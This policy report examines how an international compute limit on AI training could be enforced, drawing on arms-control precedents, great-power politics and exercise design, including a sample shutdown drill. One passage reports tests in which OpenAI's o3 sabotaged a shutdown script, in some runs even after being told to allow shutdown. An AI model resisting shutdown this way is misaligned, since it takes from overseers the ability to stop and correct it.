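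Civilian users raise a legal problem as well as a moral one. The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and requires attackers to take all feasible precautions. A company's training run does not obviously qualify as a military objective. Article XII calls for parties to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This standard is looser than existing law and could not replace it.

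### The case against deterrence by sabotage

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique of MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) in 2025. Mazarr restates it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious moment to strike. Each would be close to paranoid about the other, so a misread signal could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also doubts that rivals can reliably follow each other's progress. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the victim may not know who sabotaged it, which was much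 less of a worry with nuclear missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States would spy on each other and consider attacks anyway, and an escalation ladder that they all understand gives them options short of war. They say attribution matters for retaliation, whereas MAIM works by disrupting the project. Their proposed red line is a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without humans. The line need not be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold.

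The reply on attribution seems right, but the one on red lines is less convincing because AI takes over research gradually. MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which each step is too small to justify a response. It also worries that fully automated research could produce a decisive lead before rivals reacted, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give rivals months or years to react. They disagree about how fast AI will improve itself, which deterrence theory can't settle.

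MIRI's more basic objection is that sabotage only delays a project. A government that believes it is competing for permanent dominance will accept a delay. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which could turn a dispute about data centres into a general war. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that even a government determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. That would be useful to its rivals, although they would learn it late.

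A compute limit would repair some of these weaknesses by replacing a vague line with a number and adding inspectors, who would supply the visibility that MAIM lacks. MIRI recommends this kind of change, with red lines at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, long before anyone automates research. A limit would not reduce the number of targets, so force is much more plausible against a small state with two or three large sites than against the United States or China, which also have nuclear weapons.

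Mazarr instead wants Washington and Beijing to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to hide, disperse and harden them so that an attack would fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, also favour resilience, and hope to avoid disrupting American progress. Such measures could well calm a rivalry, but they would also make a compute limit harder to enforce, because dispersed and hardened data centres would protect violators as well as compliant companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains.

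The case for planning to use force depends mainly on whether dangerous AI arrives gradually, which negotiators will not know when they write an agreement. Mazarr expects many small steps, with no single moment at which one country could impose its will. If so, there is time for inspections and sanctions, and threatening war over a training run would be reckless. If one run could produce a model that nobody can control, inspections and sanctions would be too slow, and a government might reasonably want the option of force.

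### What to prepare

Governments can do much of the preparation without making an attack more likely. The most useful step is to keep civilian services away from the largest training clusters. If hospitals and banks use computers at separate sites, with tested backups elsewhere, officials can more readily cut the power to a suspect cluster, and any attack would harm fewer people. Building clusters in remote areas, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would help for the same reason.

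The agreement could also restrict how far countries harden their data centres against attack. The draft already forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other countries' satellites and similar monitoring. A ban on putting large clusters underground would go further, and new excavation would then be an early warning of a violation. Countries that recently saw drones hit data centres in the Gulf will object that they need protection from attacks unrelated to the agreement. One compromise would be to allow underground sites only if they have resident inspectors and slow links between the chips.

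Each government should decide in peacetime who may authorise a protective action, what evidence that person must see, and which independent analysts will argue against it. It can also draft the public statement then. The conditions for stopping will be the hardest part to write, and the target must be able to meet them within hours. For example, a frightened government could agree overnight to switch off the cluster and let inspectors seal the storage. The conditions should not require it to prove that it has no other secret project, which Iraq was unable to do for weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

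A direct line to the target's leaders should stay open throughout, and the offer to stop should come both before and after the attack. Inspectors need a plan for returning, since the bombing in both Iraq and Iran left no inspectors there to see what had survived.

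## Judge whether enforcement could bind a great power

Almost every method described so far works best when the countries enforcing the limit are stronger than the violator. They would not be stronger if the violator were the United States or China, where most frontier AI development takes place. Each has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council and ways to damage the other's economy. Nobody can force either of them to stop a training run without risking nuclear war. Other countries can make a violation more visible, slower and more expensive, but whether that is enough depends largely on how much the violator wants the agreement to survive.

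| Tool | What survives against the United States or China |
|---|---|
| Inspections and formal findings | Either country can veto both under the draft agreement, but its rival can still publish satellite images and intelligence |
| Sanctions | Either can veto UN sanctions. National sanctions remain possible, but they work slowly and invite retaliation |
| Supply cutoffs | They can limit China's next cluster, though less each year as Chinese factories improve. Against the United States, they would depend on its own allies |
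| Customs seizures | They can expose chips that a government buys secretly abroad, but not chips made at home |
| Remote disablement | It works only if the violator has already accepted locks that it cannot remove |
| Criminal law | It works against companies that defy their own government, not against the government |
| Force | Sabotage might delay a run. An open attack could start a nuclear war |

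Of these, only locks and force could stop a training run within weeks. But governments have caught a great power breaking arms control treaties before, and three cases involving Moscow ended very differently.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against each other's missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a large inland radar could help direct such a defence. In the summer of 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

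*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study for the National Institute for Public Policy, describes what followed. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking satellites, but even critics of President Reagan's policy did not believe them. From 1985 they offered to stop building it if the United States stopped work on two radars in Greenland and Britain. Later they offered to remove the equipment if Washington promised not to leave the treaty, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions, and a month later the foreign minister publicly admitted that the radar was a "clear violation". Demolition was slow, and in early 1993 one building still stood five storeys high.

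The American pressure was persistent but mild. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would continue its existing weapons programmes and stop observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The United States imposed no penalty specifically for the radar. In March 1987 the administration said that compliance with old agreements was essential for new ones, but it signed another treaty with Moscow nine months later. The Pentagon wanted to declare a material breach, which would have entitled the United States to suspend or end the ABM Treaty. The State Department objected, and Reagan never declared one.

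Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to American persistence, and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over the Soviet military. These two causes are hard to separate, since Gorbachev defended the radar for four years before giving way.

According to later Russian accounts, Soviet officials expected the United States to find the radar. They knew the site broke the treaty, but a legal site at Norilsk was on permafrost and would have cost more. They also thought the United States would treat the breach as a technicality. As Iklé had warned, the prospect of detection did not deter them because they expected few consequences.

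Six years was soon enough in the Krasnoyarsk case because the radar never came into operation. In six years, 100,000 H100s could complete more than 70 consecutive training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was hiding a far more dangerous violation. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons but gave nobody a right to inspect. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug-making organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation the following March. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some leading Western scientists found this plausible.

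Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. American and British leaders pressed Gorbachev in private, partly because they wanted Soviet cooperation on German reunification and arms control. Their experts visited four sites in January 1991, but Soviet officials still denied having a weapons programme. In 1992, 13 years after the anthrax leak, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed and agreed to further visits. The visits ended within a few years, before the visitors had seen the military laboratories. In 2024 the US State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive biological weapons programme.

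Quiet diplomacy therefore produced an admission but no proof that the work had stopped. The laboratories were easy to disguise, nobody had a right to enter them, and Western leaders had other priorities. A compute agreement would have inspectors, and a large data centre is much easier to find than a laboratory. But a small cluster, or a secret team working on better algorithms, would be nearly as hard to find as Biopreparat was, and a defector might again be the first to reveal it.

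### Russia and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 of them by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. Russia reportedly began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in July 2014.

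Acton (2014), in *How to Respond to Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, argued that leaving the treaty or building matching missiles would do Moscow a favour. Russian leaders had complained for a decade that the treaty denied them weapons they needed, whereas the United States already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft. Acton wanted Washington to make the Russian missile less useful, by testing radar-carrying airships in Eastern Europe if Russia did not correct the violation within about six months. (One of these airships broke loose in Maryland in 2015 and damaged power lines in Pennsylvania, and Congress cut the programme's funding.)

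The Obama administration considered economic and military responses, but Koch and colleagues found no public sign that it acted on any of them. By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile, according to American officials. The Trump administration sanctioned two Russian companies and began developing a missile of its own. In February 2019 it gave notice that it would withdraw from the treaty, which ended that August, five years after the public accusation. The United States tested a ground-launched missile of the banned range 16 days later. Russia kept its missiles, and Ukraine said in 2025 that Russia had fired some at Ukrainian targets.

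In War on the Rocks' *How to Respond to Russian Violations of the INF Treaty*, Thomas Moore, a former Senate arms control adviser, warned against treating Krasnoyarsk as a precedent because Moscow had probably wanted the ABM Treaty more than Washington did, but might not have wanted the INF Treaty at all. Moore also thought secrecy weakened the American response, because the evidence came from sources too sensitive to share and officials could do little more than state that Russia had cheated.

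The difference in motive probably explains most of the difference in outcome. Threatening to end a treaty does little to deter a violator that would be glad to see it end. Koch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their other three cases (Germany after the First World War, Iraq and North Korea). In all three, the violator generally cared more about cheating than the other governments cared about stopping it, and the threat of military action seemed to be the best inducement to comply. Krasnoyarsk was the only one of their four cases that ended peacefully in compliance. But they chose cases in which somebody had cheated, so their study cannot show how often states keep agreements because they fear the response.

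### Would only one side comply?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, also published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would cheat while the United States complied. They say American law enforces treaties at home, whereas the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored the rules. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They expect inspections to fail because nobody can usefully cap computing power, model weights, talent or electricity, and because the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing email. They want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools, and to advance as quickly as possible.

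An American company that breaks a limit has to worry about courts, journalists and employees who can speak freely, while a Chinese company working for the state has less to fear from any of them. But democracies also cheat. Koch and colleagues describe how Germany's Weimar Republic secretly evaded the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its army. China also has reason to fear American cheating, because the United States has many more chips with which to exploit a breach.

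Dodge and Hochberg's doubts about inspection are also hard to reconcile with their own remedy of keeping chips from China. If governments can track chips well enough to do that, they can count them, which is a large part of enforcing a compute limit. They admit that smugglers and cloud customers already get around export controls, and they cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain will last only five to ten years. Their doubts are more persuasive about how permitted chips are used, since inspectors can check that only with access to the data centre or trustworthy equipment inside it.

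Both works draw on the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that meaningful arms control is possible only between states that do not need it. The INF Treaty is some evidence against this, because two hostile nuclear powers destroyed thousands of missiles under it. Gray's supporters could answer that relations were already improving when the two powers signed the treaty, and that Russia broke it after relations got worse.

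Denying chips to China would also do nothing about a dangerous American model. Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after testers told it to allow the shutdown. Even if China is likely to cheat, someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI has much less reason to prefer a race than someone who worries mainly about China's use of AI.

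### Threatening to resume training

A country that cannot punish another can still stop cooperating with it. If either China or the United States trained past the limit, the other could resume its own frontier training without anyone's permission. That prospect can deter a government that prefers the agreement to a race, although Iklé thought a mere return to competition was too weak to deter anyone.

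The 1980s provide some support for this. From late 1983 the United States deployed new missiles in Europe while offering to give them up if the Soviet Union gave up its own. Under the INF Treaty that followed, the Soviet Union removed four warheads for every American one, according to War on the Rocks. Fear of a race may also have helped produce the ABM Treaty. Koch and colleagues report that the Soviet Union was worried about a planned American missile defence and did not want to compete in defensive and offensive weapons at once.

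Suppose a potential violator puts the value of keeping the agreement at C, of winning a decisive lead at W, and of a race in which both sides train at N. Let t be the chance that the other side resumes soon enough to prevent the decisive lead. Cheating does not pay if

C > tN + (1 − t)W

If a violator values a violation that draws no response (W) at 10, keeping the agreement (C) at 6 and a race (N) at 4, the chance of a response (t) has to be above 67% to deter it. If the violator dreads a race, so that N is −10, a chance above 20% is enough. If N is 7, the violator would rather race than keep the agreement, and even a certain response will not deter it. Russia seems to have preferred a race in this way when it violated the INF Treaty.

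A state that threatens to resume training must also be willing to do it. Suppose resuming would cut its chance of being dominated by its rival by 50 percentage points but raise the chance of a catastrophe for everyone by 5 points. Resuming then makes sense only if the state considers the catastrophe less than ten times as bad as being dominated. Few governments that signed out of fear of extinction would think so. A government that fears a race is hurt more by the threat, but is also less believable when it makes the threat itself. The threat therefore works best when it is made to a government that fears a race by one that does not.

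Resuming training also takes time. Suppose China starts a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s, and the United States finds out on day 20 and needs ten days to restart its own training. With the same number of chips, the American run would finish 30 days after the Chinese one. With three times as many chips, it would finish 11 days after. If the roles were reversed and China had a third as many chips as the American violator, the Chinese run would finish almost three months after the American one.

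A month's delay might not matter if AI improves gradually, but it could be decisive if the first finished model quickly builds better ones. The threat to resume training is also weaker against a violator that is already ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that China's nearest company would need about six months to catch up if the United States paused alone. An American government that broke the limit with that lead might not worry much about China resuming. Dividing computing power more equally would make each side's threat closer in strength, but the United States would be reluctant to agree to that.

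A partial response would be less dangerous than a full return to racing. The injured side could train only up to the size that the violator had reached, with inspectors present, and stop when the violator stopped. It could also follow Acton's approach of reducing what the violator gains, for example by fixing software flaws before the new model can exploit them. That would help against a government that wants a cyberweapon, but it would do little about a model that its own developers cannot control.

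### Leaders who fear the technology themselves

Scher and colleagues put more trust in self-interest. They call the race to superintelligence "lose-lose" and think leaders who understood the danger would stop their own projects and act against others. In the formula, W would fall so low that nobody would want the lead. Enforcement would then deal mainly with mistakes, rogue companies and governments that did not share the fear.

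If leaders believed this, it would restrain them more reliably than any penalty in the table. Nuclear history is somewhat encouraging, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though nobody could have forced the United States or the Soviet Union to hold back. But fear of nuclear war did not stop either country from building the weapons, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads. That is a worrying precedent for superintelligence, because building it may be as dangerous as using it.

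The belief would also have to last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades, and even 20 years would include five American presidential elections. New leaders can make a country more or less compliant. Gorbachev gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, but Koch and colleagues say that Russia became careless about compliance again under Vladimir Putin.

A future president might accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general but trust American engineers to control it. W would still be high for that president. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. If some leaders become convinced while others have doubts, inspections and the threat to resume will still matter a great deal.

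### Leaving the agreement

A great power that no longer wants the limit can withdraw instead of cheating. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows this if a government decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice and spend that year helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. This includes either moving its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad, into the control of someone the Executive Council approves, or making them permanently inoperable.

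Many treaties require a country to give notice before it withdraws, such as 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention and a year under the Outer Space Treaty. Great powers often respect these periods when waiting does them little harm. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, but it suspended its INF obligations as soon as the notice period began. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear treaty with no provision for suspension. A government in a hurry to train an AI model could likewise suspend its obligations under a compute treaty without waiting out the notice period.

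A great power is even less likely to surrender its chips. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any they could readily find in earlier treaties. At 2025 prices, a country with ten million H100s would have to give up about $310 billion of hardware, as well as the equipment to make more. If the United States or China left the agreement because it wanted more powerful AI, it would have to give up the means of building it. Probably neither would comply, and the other members would then face an open violation by a great power.

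Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Besides mutual kill switches, they mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew. They could do this without anyone entering the withdrawing state's territory. But the owner would have to accept that risk in advance, and a small host country might not dare to seize American or Chinese property.

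The withdrawal terms could still provide an early warning. If they required a departing state to switch off its largest clusters in the first week, with inspectors watching, a refusal would reveal its intentions almost a year before the withdrawal took effect.

### What the talks of autumn 2026 settled

During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue would be in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel, or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super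 intelligence", while Xinhua called it artificial intelligence.

The presidents' November agreement on military decisions is just as vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how it will work. Three days before the two leaders met, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese customers rent abroad. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, AsiaOne reported.

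None of these announcements sets a compute limit, provides for inspectors or specifies a response to a violation. The incident channel is probably the most useful result for enforcement, because a threat to resume training works only if the other side knows what prompted it and how to end it. Senior officials should run the channel. In the Krasnoyarsk case, Koch and colleagues found that talks in the ABM Treaty's standing commission had no discernible effect because neither delegation could depart from its government's position. The channel also depends on both sides answering, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

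Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree to count a suspected secret cluster of 10,000 or more AI chips as an incident, and to have each government answer the other's questions about it within 36 hours. This would show whether the two governments are willing to discuss their chips at all, without requiring either to admit inspectors.

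## Test the response in exercises

Few of the people who would have to stop a prohibited training run have practised doing it. They can practise by responding to an invented violation under a time limit, which reveals faults that are hard to see in a written plan.

Some of these faults are legal. A plan may tell the police to cut the power without anyone having checked what happens if two companies share the building. Others appear only when people have to hurry. The plan may require a minister's approval, which could take a day if the minister is travelling. Countries may also hold incompatible evidence. One may have satellite heat readings, another a list of serial numbers, and a third a secret source that it won't describe to the others. An official with all the necessary powers may also decline to use them, but an exercise can reveal this only if that official takes part.

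### Four kinds of exercise

| Type | What happens | What it tests well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Officials talk through a scenario around a table | Unclear roles, missing powers, disagreements about thresholds | Whether anyone can do what they say they would do |
| Command exercise | Officials work at their own desks and phones while controllers send them invented reports | Speed of decisions, and whether messages get through | Problems at the site |
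| Live drill | Inspectors, police and engineers shut down real machines | Travel, access, equipment, backup generators | Surprise, because everyone knows the date |
| Unannounced test | Testers start without warning the people who must respond | Everyday alertness and staffing | Most of the response, because it usually covers one step |

Unannounced tests can produce embarrassing results. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers got mock weapons and explosives past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2007, GAO investigators set up a sham company, obtained a genuine licence to buy radioactive material in 28 days, and then altered it to remove the quantity limit. A treaty body could similarly have a sham company try to rent 10,000 chips, or send a crate of broken AI servers through a cargo airport under a false description.

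### Searching Namibia for a nuclear test

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not yet in force, so nobody can request an on-site inspection under it. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for those inspections, therefore has to rely on exercises. Its latest ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). External evaluators watched the stand-in inspectors. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reports that the teams searched about 900 square kilometres for planted sites and that the exercise cost N$150 million (roughly US$9 million). Staff in Vienna supported the field team, so the exercise also tested the link with headquarters.

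A six-week timeline works for a nuclear explosion because the explosion leaves traces in the ground, but it would be far too slow for a training run on 10,000 H100s, which passes the draft treaty's ceiling in three days.

The CTBTO has held only two other exercises of this kind, in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. It planned to hold the third in Sri Lanka in 2025, according to its *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*, but later moved it to Namibia. The organisation generally limits professional staff to seven years' service, so few staff who learned from the Jordan exercise can still have been there 12 years later.

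### Mock challenge inspections

By 2002 at least eight countries had held mock challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002). In Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard. At a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change, too many to search, so the inspectors concentrated on large trucks. In a British exercise, the person playing the accuser's observer had a list of things to find out, but the hosts confined this observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused the hosts of hiding essential information.

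The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let inspectors search private cars leaving a site. This problem would be worse for AI, because a one-terabyte checkpoint fits on a drive the size of a phone. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows searches of people and vehicles, and a drill would show whether there were enough searchers at the gate.

These mock inspections used teams of about ten, and a large site could need many more inspectors. Tucker therefore brought together 28 experts from eight countries to discuss a fictional inspection by a team of 30. Two airlines flew to the invented country, each with ten free seats a day, so the team could not travel together. The experts recommended sending a small advance team with enough people to watch every exit. They also noted that American officials might need a separate warrant for each owner of a site. The Executive Council's members,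 they added, might not assemble or get instructions from their capitals within 12 hours. That would not stop a chemical inspection, but under the draft AI treaty an absent member could delay an inspection.

### Interdiction drills

Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative, the network for stopping weapons-related shipments, combine several kinds of exercise in one event. In December 2025, experts from 26 countries met in Tokyo for a discussion exercise that covered cryptocurrency payments and technology transfers without physical cargo. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces also held live exercises at sea, and Japan's coast guard, customs, police and foreign ministry practised in Tokyo Bay. The initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025) describes these activities but gives no times, success rates or failures, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants performed.

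More than 60 officials from 13 countries took part in a smaller event in Oslo in June 2026, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). They practised coordinating within and between governments, and discussed what to do with seized cargo. Officials who seize smuggled chips will also have to decide what to do with them, and a treaty body could use events like this to settle that beforehand.

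### Games about AI crises

Senior officials have already taken part in exercises about AI emergencies, though none of those described here was about enforcing a compute limit. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to a scenario in which criminals had used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. They spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They could not independently assess the model and had to rely on what its developer told them. International negotiations were too slow to help.

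Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. An official ordering a shutdown at a national AI champion would face the same pressure. A numerical compute limit should shorten the first debate, but it does not reduce this reluctance.

RAND has run a much larger series in the United States, with 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, according to Rich Girven. Each session lasts two hours. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which players advised the president during a massive cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. Before they knew the cause, players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI. They also wanted a plan to find and shut down the compromised systems, but said the United States had neither a plan nor the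 means to carry one out.

A second report called *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior government officials. The scenario involved a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Again, the players' recommendations depended on unsettled questions, including when to escalate and whether to restrict AI models or act against the people misusing them.

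In a July 2026 war game, members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to Chinese cyberattacks during a Taiwan crisis (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that AI companies are privately rehearsing the aftermath of a disaster. Government and company staff should practise together at least some of the time, because officials will need the companies' engineers during a shutdown.

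These were discussion exercises, so they could show that a plan was missing but not whether one would work. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) offers some early evidence about what to practise first. It ranks mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top under almost every strategy it considers, but so far this ranking rests on ratings of only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each rated at most twice.

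### A sample exercise with 10,000 chips

This example combines a command exercise with a live drill. A company in a member country is secretly training on 10,000 H100s, with 8,000 in a warehouse and 2,000 at a second site 300 km away. Its government cooperates with the inspectors. The run began nine and a half hours before the first report and will pass 10^24 FLOP 60 hours after it. Only the controllers know this.

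| Hours after first report | Event | Decision due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts report that an undeclared warehouse is giving off about 10 MW of heat | Request an inspection now, or ask for an explanation first? |
| 3 | A chip register shows 6,000 chips that their last owner cannot produce | Will each government accept the other's evidence? |
| 8 | The Executive Council meets by video, but one delegate has no instructions | Approve the inspection? |
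| 12 | Vans leave the warehouse at the end of a shift | May local police search them? |
| 20 | The inspectors land, and two of them lack visas | Send the others ahead? |
| 30 | The inspectors enter, and the operator says the chips are forecasting the weather | Are there reasonable grounds for a pause? (due by hour 32) |
| 34 | A hospital turns out to be using other machines in the building | Which circuits can officials cut safely? |
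| 36 | A judge asks who will pay if the accusation is wrong | Sign the order? |
| 38 | Police cut the grid supply, and diesel generators start | Who may stop the generators? |
| 40 | The warehouse chips stop, and logs reveal the second site | Extend the order to the second site? |
| 54 | The second site stops | Which storage must officials seal, and has a copy left? |
| 60 | The run would have passed the ceiling | None |

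For the live part of an exercise, the treaty body could rent a declared data centre, run a harmless program on it and let officials cut the power. Renting 10,000 chips for a day would cost $480,000 at $2 per chip per hour.

The response passes if

total computation when the last chip stops < 10^24 FLOP

If the team keeps to the schedule, the total is about 7.5 × 10^23. If it never finds the second site, the 2,000 chips there can finish the run alone from a saved checkpoint, but not until hour 140. Stopping 80% of the chips at hour 40 therefore gives the team more than three extra days to find the rest.

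| Measurement | How to record it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to confirm | From the first report to a written finding | 32 hours |
| Time to decide | From the finding to a signed order | 4 hours |
| Time to act | From the order until the last chip stops | 18 hours |
| Share of chips stopped | Power readings at both sites | 80% by hour 40, 100% by hour 54 |
| Lawful work interrupted | Length of the hospital's outage, and chip-hours that other customers lose | Hospital on backup within 15 minutes |

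The three times add up to 54 hours, which leaves six in reserve. With 10,000 B200s the run would pass the ceiling about 21 hours after the first report, which is less time than the draft gives a host to admit inspectors. Treaty members should run that version too, even though they will probably fail it, because it would show them which deadlines to shorten. (A failure would not mean that a real run had become dangerous, because the ceiling is well below the scale that probably would be.)

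### A false alarm and a powerful suspect

A second round opens the same way, but the accusation is false. The warehouse contains a cryptocurrency mine, and the 6,000 missing chips are in a declared data centre whose owner entered the wrong serial numbers. The players should not know which round they are in. Otherwise, a team could pass every time by shutting down whatever the analysts reported. A reasonable pass mark is that the inspectors clear the site within six hours of entering and nobody cuts the power. If somebody does, the controllers should record how long the power stays off and when the owner receives an offer of compensation.

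In a third round, the warehouse is in the United States or China, and that country vetoes the inspection at hour 8. Nobody can enter, so the 60-hour mark no longer applies. The controllers could instead measure how long the other members take to compare evidence, reach the accused government's leaders and start their prepared sanctions and supply cutoffs. To pass, the members might need to get an answer from the accused within 36 hours and have the first measures in force within 72. The United States and China should each play the accused at least once.

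This round also has to include side effects. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That was the organisers' judgement, but players who must deal with such consequences will probably think harder before ordering a cutoff.

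### What an exercise can get wrong

Players know their decisions will have no real consequences, so they may act more boldly than they would in office. They also know when the exercise will start, and its organisers have had months to choose a suitable place. *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), a CTBTO conference poster, says some artificiality is inevitable. Treaty members can reduce it by using the officials who would decide in a real case, starting at an inconvenient hour, and making players draft the actual order and find the money for it.

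Agencies also have an incentive to make exercises easy, and they often write the scenario. In the US military's Millennium Challenge exercise of 2002, Paul Van Riper, a retired general commanding the enemy side, sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers returned the ships to the exercise and later restricted what the enemy side could do. Independent controllers should therefore write the scenario, and the team playing the violator should be free to win. AI could help by playing a less predictable opponent. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which an AI played Russia against NATO defence attachés. Outside experts on Russia judged how plausible its behaviour was, though the evaluators disagreed about parts of its performance.

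A violator can also learn from an exercise, especially if it takes part. The Proliferation Security Initiative's members consider their exercises a warning to smugglers, which is a fair reason to hold some exercises publicly. Governments can practise travel, voting and shutdowns together while testing their intelligence methods privately. They can publish how long the response took without revealing how analysts found the site.

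Exercises can also alarm a rival. In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Governments can announce the month of a test without giving the date, and practise military options only in discussion exercises.

Political will is the hardest thing to test. Several countries practised challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, yet no member requested a real one in the treaty's first 25 years. Tucker's experts thought one or two real inspections a year would be healthy and discussed whether a country should request one just to test the procedure. How members respond to small real violations, such as late declarations, would be better evidence of will than any game, but still weak evidence of whether they would confront a great power.

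### How often to test

A response that works only 80% of the time would still pass five exercises in a row about a third of the time. Treaty members would need 29 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the response works at least 90% of the time, assuming the exercises resemble a real violation. At the CTBTO's pace of three exercises in 18 years, 29 exercises would take more than 150 years.

Small tests can produce results much faster. A treaty body could phone each member's duty officer at a random hour every month, or ask a judge to process a practice order. With 30 members, monthly calls would give 360 results a year. Individual steps have to be very reliable, because a response that depends on ten independent steps, each working 99% of the time, works only about 90% of the time.

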